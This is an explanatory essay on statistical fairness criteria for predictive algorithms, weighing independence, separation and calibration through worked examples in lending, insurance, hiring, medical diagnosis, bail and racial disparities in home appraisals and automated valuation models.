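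A similar choice arises for image searches. Obermeyer and colleagues mention earlier research that found searches for jobs such as chief executive returned fewer images of women. A search engine could aim to match women's share of actual chief executives or their share of the population. Someone has to decide whether the results should describe the world or widen people's idea of who can do the job, because the criterion doesn't determine this.

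### What equal acceptance can cost

Equal acceptance rates can harm the people they are supposed to help. In the loan example, the lender accepts 560 people from group a and 380 from group b. To match the rates by lending more, it must accept another 180 people from group b. If it picks them at random from those the model rejected, about 17 will repay and 163 will default, raising the default rate among its borrowers in group b from 37% to 54%.

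The lender could instead accept only 380 people from group a. If it chose whom to drop at random, it would turn away about 154 people who would have repaid, without helping anyone in group b. Better information about applicants, smaller loans or more time to repay could reduce these losses. The figures also leave out how equal acceptance might improve or worsen the groups' finances over several years. Still, the objection is strong for any good that can do serious damage, though weak for a free course that people can quit without penalty.

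Critics also worry that a firm will fill its quota carelessly, like the employer who interviewed one group thoroughly and hired from the other at random. A regulator can also check error rates to address this. This works best if the groups are equally able, since independence and separation otherwise conflict.

The remaining objection is that independence treats people with equal claims differently. To equalise acceptance rates, the lender would have to reject some applicants from group a while accepting applicants from group b with the same or lower scores. Defenders can reply that equal scores do not show equal claims if the records understate group b's ability, or if its members had to overcome more to reach the same score. The strength of this reply depends on the evidence for it, and it applies to some members of group b more than others, since a wealthy member of group b may have faced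 fewer obstacles than a poor member of group a.

### Insurance premiums

Insurance is a hard case for independence because the price is supposed to reflect the prediction. Suppose two groups of equal size buy cover, and members of group a claim $600 a year on average while members of group b claim $400. The argument for risk-proportionate pricing is that a premium pays for the risk a customer brings to the pool. If everyone pays $500, members of group b each subsidise group a by an average of $100 a year. Premiums set at each group's expected cost avoid this subsidy and satisfy calibration by group, but they violate independence.

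Another, more practical argument is that if cover is voluntary, people in group b may leave a pool that overcharges them. Once half of them have left, the average claim in the pool is $533, so the insurer has to raise the premium, which drives out more people. In the end, group a may pay $600 anyway, while group b has no insurance.

Defenders of solidarity reply that insurance exists to share misfortune, and that people should not pay more for risks they did not choose, such as an inherited disease. Compulsory cover stops low-risk customers from leaving. On this view, the subsidy is the purpose of the scheme, and nobody in group b has grounds to complain about paying it.

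But solidarity is an argument for sharing costs between the healthy and the sick, while independence compares only groups. An insurer could charge the sickest tenth of each group five times as much as everyone else and still satisfy independence. A flat premium would satisfy both solidarity and independence, but solidarity doesn't always require one. If people are responsible for how much they drive, an insurer could charge by the mile, and a group that drives more would pay more. The appropriate test would then be independence conditional on mileage.

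Whether a record is distorted also depends on what it is used for. Medical costs were a poor measure of which patients needed care, but they are what a health insurer has to pay. An insurer that prices by cost can therefore have accurate data, and anyone who objects to its prices has to appeal to solidarity or past injustice.

### Decisions that suit independence

Job advertising has most of the features that make independence a reasonable demand. Platforms decide which vacancies users see, and Baumann notes that this may limit people's opportunities. Research cited by Obermeyer and colleagues found that women were less likely than men to see adverts for highly paid jobs.

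Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women who use a platform are qualified engineers, and the platform can show an engineering vacancy to 6,000 of them. It predicts who will click and shows the advert to 4,000 men and 2,000 women. Independence would require 3,000 of each. Several facts support that demand. Both groups are qualified, so there is little reason to think they differ in what the job needs. The women may have clicked less in the past because employers in the field rarely hired women, in which case clicks are a poor measure of suitability. The advert provides information that most recipients can use or ignore, so a wrong prediction wastes a little advertising money and harms almost nobody. The employer will also assess each applicant later, so seeing the advert does not commit anyone to a job they can't do.

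The comparison should include only people who could take the job. If the advert were shown at equal rates to all men and all women, qualified or not, most of those who saw it could not take the job. But the qualification has to be a real requirement, because an unnecessary one could exclude the people the criterion is meant to protect.

A shortlist for interviews shares these features to a lesser degree. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of applicants from a poorer group who had to take odd jobs while others did unpaid internships. Their CVs may understate what they could do, and an interview takes only a few hours and gives them a chance to show it. Equal shortlisting rates are easiest to defend if the interviews are equally careful for both groups and the employer did not discourage one group from applying. Hertweck and colleagues report that vendors of hiring software often treat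 the four-fifths rule, a relaxed version of independence, as a hard constraint.

The case for independence weakens as the employer approaches a final choice. By the time a hospital appoints a surgeon, examinations and supervised operations have provided direct evidence about each candidate, and a mistake would harm patients. A gap in appointment rates would still be a reason to check that evidence for bias, but requiring equal rates would need much stronger grounds than it does for a job advert.

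## When is separation the right demand?

Separation lets a hospital treat more members of one group than another, provided that equally sick people have the same chance of treatment whatever their group. The argument for separation assumes that the outcome shows who has a claim to a favourable decision. *Classification* describes the outcome as dividing people into "strata of equal claim". Sick people have a claim to treatment, and people who would repay have a claim to a loan.

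When a predictor violates separation, one group has a higher rate of some kind of error. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan worry that this will often be a group that is already disadvantaged. Hardt and colleagues also argue that requiring separation gives firms a reason to collect better data. If a firm has to match error rates across groups, poor predictions about one group limit how accurate its predictions can be for the others.

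In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defended a related measure by distinguishing what we should believe about people from how we should treat them. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable if Bill sues for damages, but acquit John if he is charged with a crime. The juror's belief is the same in both trials, but the verdicts differ because convicting an innocent person is much worse than letting a guilty one go, while the two possible mistakes in a civil trial are about equally bad. We use predictive values, which sufficiency equalises, to decide what to believe. Hellman argued that fairness usually concerns action, which also depends on how we weigh the two kinds of error.

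The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that applied this ratio only to white defendants would plainly discriminate by race. Hellman therefore proposed comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. In an invented example, 100 Greens and 100 Blues take a test for a disease:

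| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive result | 60 | 16 |
| Sick, negative result | 6 | 22 |
| Healthy, positive result | 20 | 5 |
| Healthy, negative result | 14 | 57 |
| Sick, among positive results | 75% | 76% |
| Healthy, among negative results | 70% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 59% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 9% | 58% |

A result means almost the same thing for both groups, but the test misses sick Blues about six times as often as sick Greens. It also wrongly flags healthy Greens about seven times as often as healthy Blues.

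Hellman's measure is weaker than separation because it requires only that the ratio of false positive to false negative rates be the same across groups. If one group had a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, and another had rates of 20% and 40%, the ratios would match even though both error rates were twice as high in the second group.

### Which errors should be equal?

Whether to equalise false positives, false negatives or both depends on who is hurt by each:

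| Positive decision | A false positive hurts | A false negative hurts | Rate that matters most to the people assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for a disease | A healthy patient, treated needlessly | A sick patient, left untreated | Both |
| Grant a loan | The lender, and often the borrower who defaults | An applicant who would have repaid | False negative |
| Detain before trial | A defendant who would not have reoffended | Victims of a later crime | False positive |
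| Investigate for welfare fraud | An honest claimant | Taxpayers | False positive |

The size of the harm matters too. Hellman describes a doctor who recommended rabies shots for a baby after a bat got into the house. The doctor thought the baby probably didn't have rabies, but untreated rabies is fatal, so a false negative would have been far worse than needless shots. When one error is this much worse than the other, a gap between groups in its rate deserves more attention than an equal gap in the other error's rate.

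When an error hurts people other than those assessed, comparing error rates doesn't show which group bears the harm. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whose view Hellman discusses, would count the effects of criminal justice tools on everyone in a minority, including victims of crime. Much violent crime takes place within racial groups, so releasing a dangerous black defendant puts other black people at risk. Hellman replied that the relevant comparison is between the black and white people whom the tool scores. Separation compares only those people, so a court that wants to measure the effects Huq describes also needs data on victims.

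### One threshold, unequal error rates

The main statistical objection to separation is that a single threshold for everyone can produce unequal error rates, as it did with the calibrated loan score. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argued that such a gap may only reflect how risk is distributed within each group, although people might understandably read it as a sign of a flawed algorithm or flawed data. This problem, called infra-marginality, arises because a threshold determines how the decision-maker treats people at the margin, while error rates average over everyone, including people far from the threshold.

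Suppose a clinic refers every patient with at least a 20% risk of cancer for a scan. It estimates risks accurately and ignores group membership. Each group has 1,000 patients:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk patients | 500 at 30% | 500 at 60% |
| Lower-risk patients | 500 at 10% | 500 at 10% |
| Patients with cancer | 200 | 350 |
| Referred, among those with cancer | 75% | 86% |
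| Referred, among those without | 44% | 31% |

The clinic does worse for group a on both measures, although it treats patients with equal risks alike. The higher-risk patients in group a are closer to the threshold, so more of the clinic's referrals in that group turn out to be unnecessary.

No referral rule based on these risks could bring group a's error rates to group b's current level, so the clinic could equalise the rates only by making group b's worse. If it kept group a's referrals unchanged, it would have to refuse scans to 84 patients in group b with a 60% risk and refer 131 with a 10% risk. It would carry out more scans and miss 88 cancers in group b instead of 50. If group b were a disadvantaged minority with higher rates of cancer, enforcing separation would harm the people it was meant to protect. Goel warned of such harm in a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*,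 and argued that it is often better to treat people with similar risks alike.

Hellman concedes much of this. If police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, nearly all of them should go free. So a court would either convict nobody or release far more than ten guilty people for each innocent person it convicted.

The ratio of errors therefore depends on who comes before the court as well as on the standard of proof. A gap in error ratios is a reason to investigate, though it is, in Hellman's words, "not constitutive of unfairness". The records may be wrong, or the tool may compound an earlier injustice. For example, if people who left school early reoffend more often, and black defendants left early because their schools were worse, a tool that uses education makes past mistreatment a reason for harsher treatment now.

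Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give a similar reply. They think that reporting error rates can push decision-makers to improve their data and models, and that if nobody can improve the rates for one group, we should question whether to use machine learning for the decision at all. The clinic's critics could follow this advice by looking for a test that distinguishes better between group a's higher-risk patients, rather than by refusing scans to group b, which would help nobody.

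A common threshold also needs a defence. Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of fairness reflect the interests of decision-makers, such as profit, and that researchers should instead study how decisions affect people's welfare. A lender's break-even point, for example, doesn't depend on how much a loan would help the applicant. Infra-marginality is a strong objection to requiring equal error rates, but it doesn't show that a single threshold is fair.

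### Hedden's coins

In the clinic example the groups have different base rates. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that a perfectly fair predictor can violate separation even when base rates are equal. Each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. The predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. In Hedden's example, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

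| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

The predictor violates independence and separation, yet nobody is worse off because of the room they are in. It uses the only relevant fact about each person, and no other method could be expected to do better. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considered, only calibration by group is sure to hold in this kind of case. Hedden concluded that none of the others is necessary for fairness, but accepted that violating them might be some evidence of unfairness.

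*People Are Not Coins*, a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. Unlike a coin's label, which describes that coin, a credit score depends on how other people with similar records behaved, so a borrower can lose a loan because of what those people did.

The example also assumes that nobody could learn more about the coins. Suppose instead that the rooms are two groups of borrowers, and that scores in group b cluster around 50% because the lender has few records of their past payments. With the same numbers as Hedden's, the lender would reject four in ten good borrowers in group b and one in ten in group a, and its scores would still be calibrated. But the lender could reduce this gap by collecting records of rent payments or other evidence. So although Hedden's argument refutes the claim that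 every violation of separation is unfair, a violation may still be worth investigating.

### Long's graded essays

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argued that unequal false positive rates do not give anyone grounds to complain of unfairness. In one example, a teacher grades essays from two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 essays that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, two of them mistaken, and 20 Bs in section 2, four of them mistaken, so 80% of the Bs in each section are deserved.

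Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A but got a B. He complains that the teacher gave a B to 40% of the essays that deserved an A in his section (4 of 10) and only 10% of those in section 1 (2 of 20). Long accepts that Filbert can complain about the mistake, but he doesn't accept that the teacher was unfair to section 2, because a B is equally reliable in both sections.

Whether Long is right depends on why the rates differ, which the rates alone don't show. The A essays in section 2 may be closer to the borderline, in which case Filbert's essay would have received a B in either section. Or the teacher may settle doubtful cases by remembering that students in section 2 usually write weaker essays. This could make a B equally reliable in both sections, but Filbert would then have lost his A partly because of his classmates' work, which would support his complaint.

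Long also argues that equalising false positive rates requires different thresholds for reasons unrelated to anyone's interests. Suppose officials used COMPAS scores to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. A false positive would then be a payment to someone who would not have been rearrested. Black defendants have the higher false positive rate, so equalising the rates would mean setting a higher threshold for them or a lower one for white defendants.

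This is a good objection to equalising false positive rates in every decision, but it is weaker against choosing which error rate to equalise by asking whom each error hurts. An unneeded payment doesn't hurt the person who receives it, so the people assessed would care more about false negatives.

Long would set thresholds by how bad each error is, and let them differ between groups if an error is worse for one group. If a court's usual threshold is a 50% risk, and needless detention is three times as bad for one group as for others, that group's threshold should be 75%. Long thinks detention may well be worse for black defendants and their communities. That could justify a higher threshold for them, which would reduce the gap in false positive rates as a side effect.

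### Whether the features cause the outcome

Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) raised a different objection in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, using diagrams in which arrows show how variables depend on each other. They argued that in most predictions, the features come before the outcome and help to cause it. For example, a borrower's finances affect repayment, but so does luck. Separation compares people with the same outcome, so it mixes people who had good prospects but bad luck with people who had poor prospects but good luck.

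Suppose a lender predicts how many of 100 payments each borrower will make on time. The number equals the borrower's credit rating plus luck, which averages zero. Ratings average 60 in group a and 40 in group b, and both ratings and luck are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The best prediction is the rating, which has a typical error of 10.

Among borrowers who make 50 payments, however, the average prediction is 55 in group a and 45 in group b, because those from group a tended to have bad luck and those from group b good luck. The lender violates separation even though it treats everyone with the same rating alike and the ratings are unbiased.

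Baer and colleagues derived a formula that restores separation. Here it doubles each rating and subtracts the group's average. If one borrower in each group has a rating of 50, the formula predicts 40 payments for the one in group a and 60 for the one in group b, although both can expect to make 50. The typical error rises from 10 to 14. Moving all the adjusted predictions 40% of the way towards 50 keeps separation and cuts the error to 11, but the two borrowers' predictions are still 44 and 56. If ratings varied more in one group than the other, the formula would also add random noise to one group's predictions.

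Even a feature unrelated to race can cause a model to violate separation. In Baer and colleagues' loan example, interest rates do not differ by race, but a high rate makes repayment harder. Borrowers with poor credit who repay tend to have had low rates. If poor credit is more common in one group, interest rates will differ by race among people who repaid, and a model that uses only the interest rate will violate separation.

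Separation works better when the outcome causes the features. Baer and colleagues imagine an advertiser looking for programmers. Programmers visit a website about coding equally often whatever their gender, so a model that uses only those visits satisfies separation. A model that uses visits to a site popular with women does not, because those visits reveal gender but add no information about who is a programmer. Separation therefore distinguishes the two models as we would want. (The house valuations that satisfied separation had the same structure.) But the advertiser probably observes who clicks, not who is a programmer, and separation would fail if clicks were used as the outcome.

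Baer and colleagues also answered the argument that separation is attractive because a perfect predictor satisfies it. Nobody can predict luck, so the best achievable prediction is the expected outcome given the features and the group. They call this expected outcome the signal, and they proposed requiring predictions to be independent of the group among people with the same signal. The lender that predicts each borrower's rating meets this requirement.

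They acknowledged that the signal is usually unknown and suggested using a more accurate prediction instead. Another weakness is that the signal can depend on the group, so a lender that profiled applicants by race because doing so improved accuracy would satisfy the proposed replacement. The causal objection is a good reason not to impose separation on forecasts of repayment, but the replacement does not settle what information a lender may use.

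### Unequal performance across patient groups

Medical researchers often check a model by comparing its error rates, accuracy and other measures across groups of patients. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, asked when the best possible model would perform equally well in every group. They assumed that accurate prediction serves every group's interests, and described several ways in which groups of patients might differ. The table covers the four simplest. "Yes" means that the best possible model is sure to satisfy the criterion:

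| How the groups differ | Sufficiency, group left out / included | Separation, group left out / included |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors differ, but the same factors bring the same risk | Yes / Yes | No / No |
| The same risk factors bring different risks | No / Yes | No / No |
| The disease is more common in one group, with the same symptoms | No / Yes | Yes / No |
| The disease is equally common, but its symptoms differ | No / Yes | No / No |

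Separation is guaranteed only in the third case, and only if the model does not use group membership. Even then, predictive values will differ between groups, as they did in the loan example. If 40% of group a and 10% of group b have a disease, and a test has false positive and false negative rates of 10% in both groups, a positive result means an 86% chance of disease in group a and a 50% chance in group b. A doctor who ignored this difference to keep error rates equal might operate on many healthy people in group b. Giving group b patients who test positive a second, independent test of the same quality would be better than operating right away, since those who tested positive again would have a 90% chance of disease.

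A violation of separation can expose a real defect in a test. Suppose a disease is equally common in two groups, but the test detects 90% of cases in group a and only 60% in group b because it relies on symptoms typical of group a. Sick people in group b then have serious grounds for complaint, and the remedy is a test that covers their symptoms.

Pfohl and colleagues simulated these situations, training each model on 50,000 cases and testing it on 20,000. The results generally matched their theory. Including group membership improved predictions except where the other features already captured the differences in risk or revealed the group. They then used Californian census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 and, among people on low incomes, who had public health insurance. Including race and ethnicity improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group but made less difference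 to the income predictions.

They recommend adding a comparison that adjusts for differences between groups. If one group is older and older patients are harder to diagnose, for example, researchers can reweight the whole population to match that group's ages. If the model performs as badly in the reweighted population as it does for the group, age explains the gap. But if the model performs badly for older people because it was trained on too few of them, the adjusted comparison would also show no gap, even though better data could improve the model.

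Pfohl and colleagues did not use patient records, so their warning about medicine rests on the theory and simulations. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020), an earlier paper, used large-scale clinical data and reached a compatible conclusion. It recommends using fairness measures to monitor a clinical model only if researchers can relate them to the effects of the treatment or other intervention that the model guides.

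### Medical diagnosis and bail

Separation is easiest to defend when the recorded outcome is trustworthy, known for everyone and a fair basis for the decision. Diagnosing an existing disease can meet all three conditions. A biopsy can establish fairly reliably whether a patient has cancer, and researchers can give one to every participant in a study, whatever a quicker test shows. The quicker test doesn't change whether the patient has cancer. Having cancer is a good reason to receive treatment. If the test misses more cancers in one group, that group's patients suffer a harm that the researchers can measure and may be able to reduce.

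Ordinary hospital records are less suitable for checking separation. Suppose doctors order biopsies only after a positive result. If the test misses 10 of 100 cancers in group a and 40 of 100 in group b, the biopsy records will omit all of these missed cases, so the test will appear to catch every cancer in both groups. More generally, Pfohl and colleagues found that when inclusion in the data depends on both the outcome and the group or other features, researchers may be unable to test fairness without assumptions about who is missing.

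Bail decisions have difficulty meeting any of the three conditions. First, courts do not know who commits crimes, only whom the police arrest. Hellman recalls a 1970s Supreme Court case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state pointed out that police arrested more young men for drunk driving. Justice Brennan doubted the figures, because police might arrest reckless young men but make sure young women got home.

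Suppose that 400 of 1,000 defendants in each of two groups would reoffend, and that police would arrest half of the reoffenders in group a (200 people) and three quarters of those in group b (300 people). A tool that flagged 60% of the people who were arrested and 20% of everyone else would satisfy separation if arrests were used to measure reoffending. But it would flag 280 people in group a and 320 in group b, although the groups reoffended at the same rate. Hellman cites a proposal by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson to count only arrests for serious violent crime, which biased policing is less likely to distort.

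Outcomes are also missing for people whom the court detains, much as they are for applicants whom a lender rejects. Long notes that detention affects the outcome, which makes it unclear what counts as a correct decision. To see how this can mislead an audit, suppose that arrests record crime perfectly and that a tool flags 60% of future reoffenders and 20% of other defendants in both groups. Judges detain half of the flagged defendants in group a and 80% of those in group b. An auditor who can observe only the released defendants will find these rates:

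| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Released defendants who do not reoffend | 540 | 504 |
| Of these, flagged | 60 | 24 |
| False positive rate among released defendants | 11% | 5% |
| True false positive rate | 20% | 20% |

Judges detain more of the flagged members of group b, which removes more of that group's false positives from the data. As a result, the tool appears to treat group b more leniently.

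Even complete and accurate records would not show that risk is a fair basis for detention. Long suspects that detaining people before trial may violate their rights even when they would have reoffended. Hellman gives the example of prisoners who are more likely to reoffend because they were abused as children. A parole board that uses this fact may predict accurately, but it makes them suffer again for what someone else did to them.

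## Which criterion suits house valuations used for sales and mortgages?

House valuations are easier to check than predictions of crime because they estimate a home's sale price, which is known once the home sells. A mortgage lender needs this estimate because it will have to sell the home if the borrower stops paying. The lender can hire an appraiser, who usually visits the home and compares it with similar ones that sold recently, or use an automated valuation model (AVM), which produces the estimate by computer. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI in property valuation*, AVMs are used in pricing mortgages and home equity loans, and sometimes save a buyer the cost of an appraisal.

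In an American home purchase, the lender orders the appraisal after the buyer and seller have agreed on a price, and the appraiser knows that price. The lender must then base the loan on the lower of the price and the appraisal (Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues, 2024, *Home Purchase Appraisals in Minority Neighborhoods*). Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $300,000 and plans to borrow 80% of it, or $240,000. If the appraisal is $285,000, 80% of the lower figure is $228,000. The buyer must find another $12,000, accept worse loan terms, persuade the seller to take less or give up the purchase. An appraisal of $315,000 would not change the loan, because the lender would still use the price.

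A low appraisal often hurts the seller more than the buyer. Peter (2022), in *Faulty Evidence and Misdiagnosed Solutions*, cites research in which 56% of low appraisals led to a lower price, rising to 80% when the appraisal fell short by 7% to 8%. A lower price helps a buyer who was about to overpay. But Jackson (2024), in *Mind the Appraisal Gap*, found that a low appraisal more than doubled the chance that the lender refused the loan, and both sides may then lose the sale. When an owner refinances, a low appraisal limits how much they can borrow. An appraisal that is too high gives the lender less security than it expects and may leave the borrower owing more than the home would sell for.

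### What each criterion would test

| Criterion | Requirement for house valuations | What a violation would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Values have the same distribution in every group of neighbourhoods | Some neighbourhoods have less valuable homes, for whatever reason |
| Conditional independence on chosen features | Comparable homes, such as those of the same size and age, have the same distribution of values | The market, the valuer or some omitted feature lowers values in certain neighbourhoods |
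| Separation | Homes that sold for the same price have the same distribution of values | The valuer treats equally priced homes differently |
| Sufficiency | Homes with the same value sell for the same range of prices | A valuation is a less reliable guide, or is off by a different amount, in some neighbourhoods |

Independence is the wrong criterion for a lender's valuations. Brookings' *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* reports that homes in majority-black neighbourhoods tend to be older and smaller than those elsewhere, so part of the difference in value comes from the homes themselves. A lender that ignored this would lend against value that did not exist. Independence is still useful for describing inequality. Brookings found that median home values were 55% lower in majority-black areas than in white ones. That gap matters a great deal for family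 wealth, but it doesn't show that anyone valued a home wrongly.

We should use separation, which compares homes with the same price, to find out whether an appraiser is biased. Finding out whether the housing market is biased requires conditional independence, which compares similar homes, so the result depends on what we count as similar. For example, suppose two identical houses sell for $300,000 in a white neighbourhood and $240,000 in a black neighbourhood. An appraiser who predicts both prices exactly satisfies separation and sufficiency but violates conditional independence. An appraiser who values both houses at $300,000 satisfies conditional independence but violates the other two criteria.

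Separation and sufficiency conflict whenever valuations are imperfect and prices differ between neighbourhoods, as in the earlier example. Which matters more depends on the transaction. In a purchase, the lender never lends against more than the agreed price. Slightly overvaluing some homes therefore costs the lender little unless the buyer has agreed to overpay, while undervaluing them can block a sale. This favours separation. In a refinancing, there is no new price, so the lender relies on the valuation alone and has a stronger reason to want sufficiency.

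### Appraisals below the contract price

Most research on purchases counts low appraisals, meaning those below the price in the contract. Freddie Mac, one of two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, examined more than 12 million appraisals from 2015 to 2020. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates both companies, later published figures for 27.7 million, in FHFA's *PAVE Update on Property Valuation Inequalities*. Both sorted homes by the majority group in their census tract, an area of a few thousand people:

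| Share of appraisals below the contract price | White areas | Black areas | Hispanic areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freddie Mac, 2015–2020 | 7.4% | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| FHFA, 2013–2023 | 8.1% | 13.9% | 16.1% |

The two datasets overlap, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Neither row adjusts for differences between the homes or the buyers.

Comparing these shares is a rough test of separation, because it measures each appraisal against the home's price. But it pools homes at all prices, which can be misleading. In the two-neighbourhood example, Model 2 satisfied separation exactly, yet about 60% of its valuations in the more expensive neighbourhood were below the price, compared with 40% in the cheaper one. A gap in low appraisals therefore needs further analysis before it counts as evidence against appraisers.

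Grodzicki and colleagues, who work at the FHFA, did this with appraisals from 2015 to 2019. Before any adjustment, low appraisals were 66% more likely in a neighbourhood where half the residents were black than in one with no black residents. The difference fell to 23% after the researchers controlled for the home, the comparable sales the appraiser chose, the neighbourhood, local price trends and the individual appraiser.

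The data still lacked some relevant facts, such as recent changes in a neighbourhood. Grodzicki and colleagues therefore used each area's racial make-up in 1970 to predict its present make-up, and measured how the rate of low appraisals varied with that prediction. Recent changes are unlikely to be related to where people lived in 1970. This method gave a difference of 13%, or 1.1 percentage points. It would overstate the effect of race if segregation had left lasting features that appraisers notice but the data and the contract price don't reflect.

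The difference largely disappeared when appraisers had worked in the neighbourhood before, or when many appraisals had taken place there recently. General experience did not have this effect. Grodzicki and colleagues concluded that appraisers who lack local information use race as a substitute for it, which economists call statistical discrimination. Model 1 similarly used a neighbourhood's average price to make up for a noisy signal. Sellers still lose from this, even if no appraiser is prejudiced, but the explanation suggests that assigning appraisers who know the area would help.

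Jackson, an economist at a federal banking regulator, also compared appraisals by the buyer's race. In neighbourhoods where most residents belonged to minorities, minority buyers were nearly twice as likely as white buyers to receive a low appraisal. Elsewhere, black and Hispanic buyers were less likely than white buyers to receive one. An audit that compared only neighbourhoods would miss both patterns. He found that in minority neighbourhoods, appraisers used more distant comparable homes when the buyer was black or Asian. He warned against treating the disparities as proof of discrimination, because unrecorded differences between neighbourhoods might explain them.

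Critics argue that the contract price may be too high. Peter, of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, suggested that inexperienced first-time buyers with small deposits overpay, and that a low appraisal protects them. In data similar to Freddie Mac's, AEI found that differences in borrowers, their finances and the size of their loans could explain about 85% of the gap for black areas and 29% for Hispanic areas. When AEI applied all its controls, the gap vanished for black areas and halved for Hispanic areas.

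If overpaying were common, however, these buyers should have paid more than earlier buyers of similar homes. According to Brookings, Freddie Mac's economists looked for such a difference between racial groups and found no meaningful one. The FHFA researchers' and AEI's results are also hard to compare directly, because AEI controlled for borrowers' finances while the FHFA researchers concentrated on the home, the area and the appraiser.

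Brookings' *How racial bias in appraisals affects the devaluation of homes in majority-Black neighborhoods* gives a much larger estimate, finding that the median appraisal in such neighbourhoods was 15% lower than sale prices and other characteristics would predict. This is hard to reconcile with the same study's finding that 87% of appraisals there were at or above the contract price. The medians for appraisals and sales came from different datasets, which may not cover the same homes, so the smaller estimates based on individual appraisals are more reliable.

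In the FHFA's data, the gap in the rate of low appraisals between black and white areas fell from 6.0 percentage points before mid-2021 to 3.8 between spring 2022 and the end of 2023. The gap between Hispanic and white areas fell from 8.3 to 5.1 over the same periods. Part of the change came from more low appraisals in white areas. The Dallas Examiner reported a study by James Carr and Michela Zonta in which the rate of low appraisals fell from 14.8% to 10.3% in the black communities with the largest shares of black borrowers.

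Goldstein and Squires (2026), in *Mortgage lending transparency matters more than ever*, credit federal attention to appraisal bias for the improvement. The FHFA, however, said that establishing a cause would take further analysis. The housing market was also changing quickly. In mid-2022 nearly 16% of all appraisals were below the contract price, up from less than 10% in most earlier years. The public data don't show whether the improvement has lasted, because the FHFA has released no annual figures after 2023. The figures for small areas also have gaps. The Abell Foundation's *Evidence of Racial Bias in Home Appraisals in the Baltimore Metropolitan Area* (2025) includes an appendix on how suppressed and missing data vary with a neighbourhood's racial make-up.

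### Refinancing and automated valuations

Refinancing offers a more direct test of how appraisers treat owners, because appraisers and owners often meet, but there is no contract price to compare with the appraisal. Williamson and Palim (2022), in *Appraising the Appraisal*, instead compared 1.8 million appraisals from 2019 and 2020 with estimates from two of the AVMs owned by Fannie Mae, the other company that buys mortgages. In majority-black neighbourhoods, the median appraisal was 1.8% above the first AVM's estimate for white owners and 0.3% below it for black owners. With the second AVM, it was 0.6% above for white owners and 0.6% below for black owners.

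The largest disparity was in high valuations. In these neighbourhoods, appraisers valued 23% of white-owned homes at least 10% above the first AVM's estimate, compared with 13% of black-owned homes. They valued homes at least 10% below the estimate at similar rates for both groups. A test that counted only low appraisals would therefore have missed most of the disparity.

When appraisers overvalued white-owned homes, a common reason was that they had used comparable sales from outside the immediate area. Bias could explain this, but so could gentrification, if white owners tended to live on streets that were improving faster than the estimates of the automated valuation model (AVM) reflected. If the AVM, which serves as the benchmark, undervalued every home in a black neighbourhood, an equally biased appraiser would also look accurate.

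Researchers disagree about what other refinancing data show. AEI studied more than 240,000 loans and concluded that racial bias by appraisers was uncommon. Peter told Congress that a 2021 paper by Ambrose and colleagues had confirmed this. But according to Jackson, the 2022 version found that appraisals were systematically lower, relative to AVM estimates, for black and Hispanic owners than for white owners of comparable homes.

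AVMs can have disparities of their own. Researchers at the Urban Institute, a think tank, found that AVM errors were larger relative to the sale price in majority-black neighbourhoods. In *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods*, Neal, Zhu and Young (2021) attributed this to consistently lower sale prices. A $15,000 error, for instance, is 5% of the price of a $300,000 home and 15% of that of a $100,000 home.

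If errors were $15,000 at every price and in every neighbourhood, the AVM could satisfy separation and still have larger percentage errors in black neighbourhoods, where homes are cheaper. That would matter to owners there, because the same error would remove a larger share of what they could borrow. But an auditor would have to compare errors within each price range to find out whether the AVM treated similarly priced homes differently. The auditor would also need to check the direction of the errors, because an average that ignores direction can't show whether the AVM undervalues homes or is merely imprecise.

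Veros, a company that sells an AVM, found no racial pattern in its model's errors. National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias* reported that the differences associated with black, Hispanic and Asian areas were at most a hundredth of a percentage point. Veros also accounted for the age and size of homes and how often they sold, which might explain part of the contrast with the Urban Institute's results. However, Veros was testing its own product, and other AVMs may perform differently.

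Many automated valuation models (AVMs) have lacked information about a home's condition. According to The MReport, they also need enough comparable sales nearby, and Urban Institute researchers warned that using those sales may carry past racial bias into new valuations. Even so, there is convincing evidence that AVMs discriminate less than human appraisers, according to Tech Policy Press.

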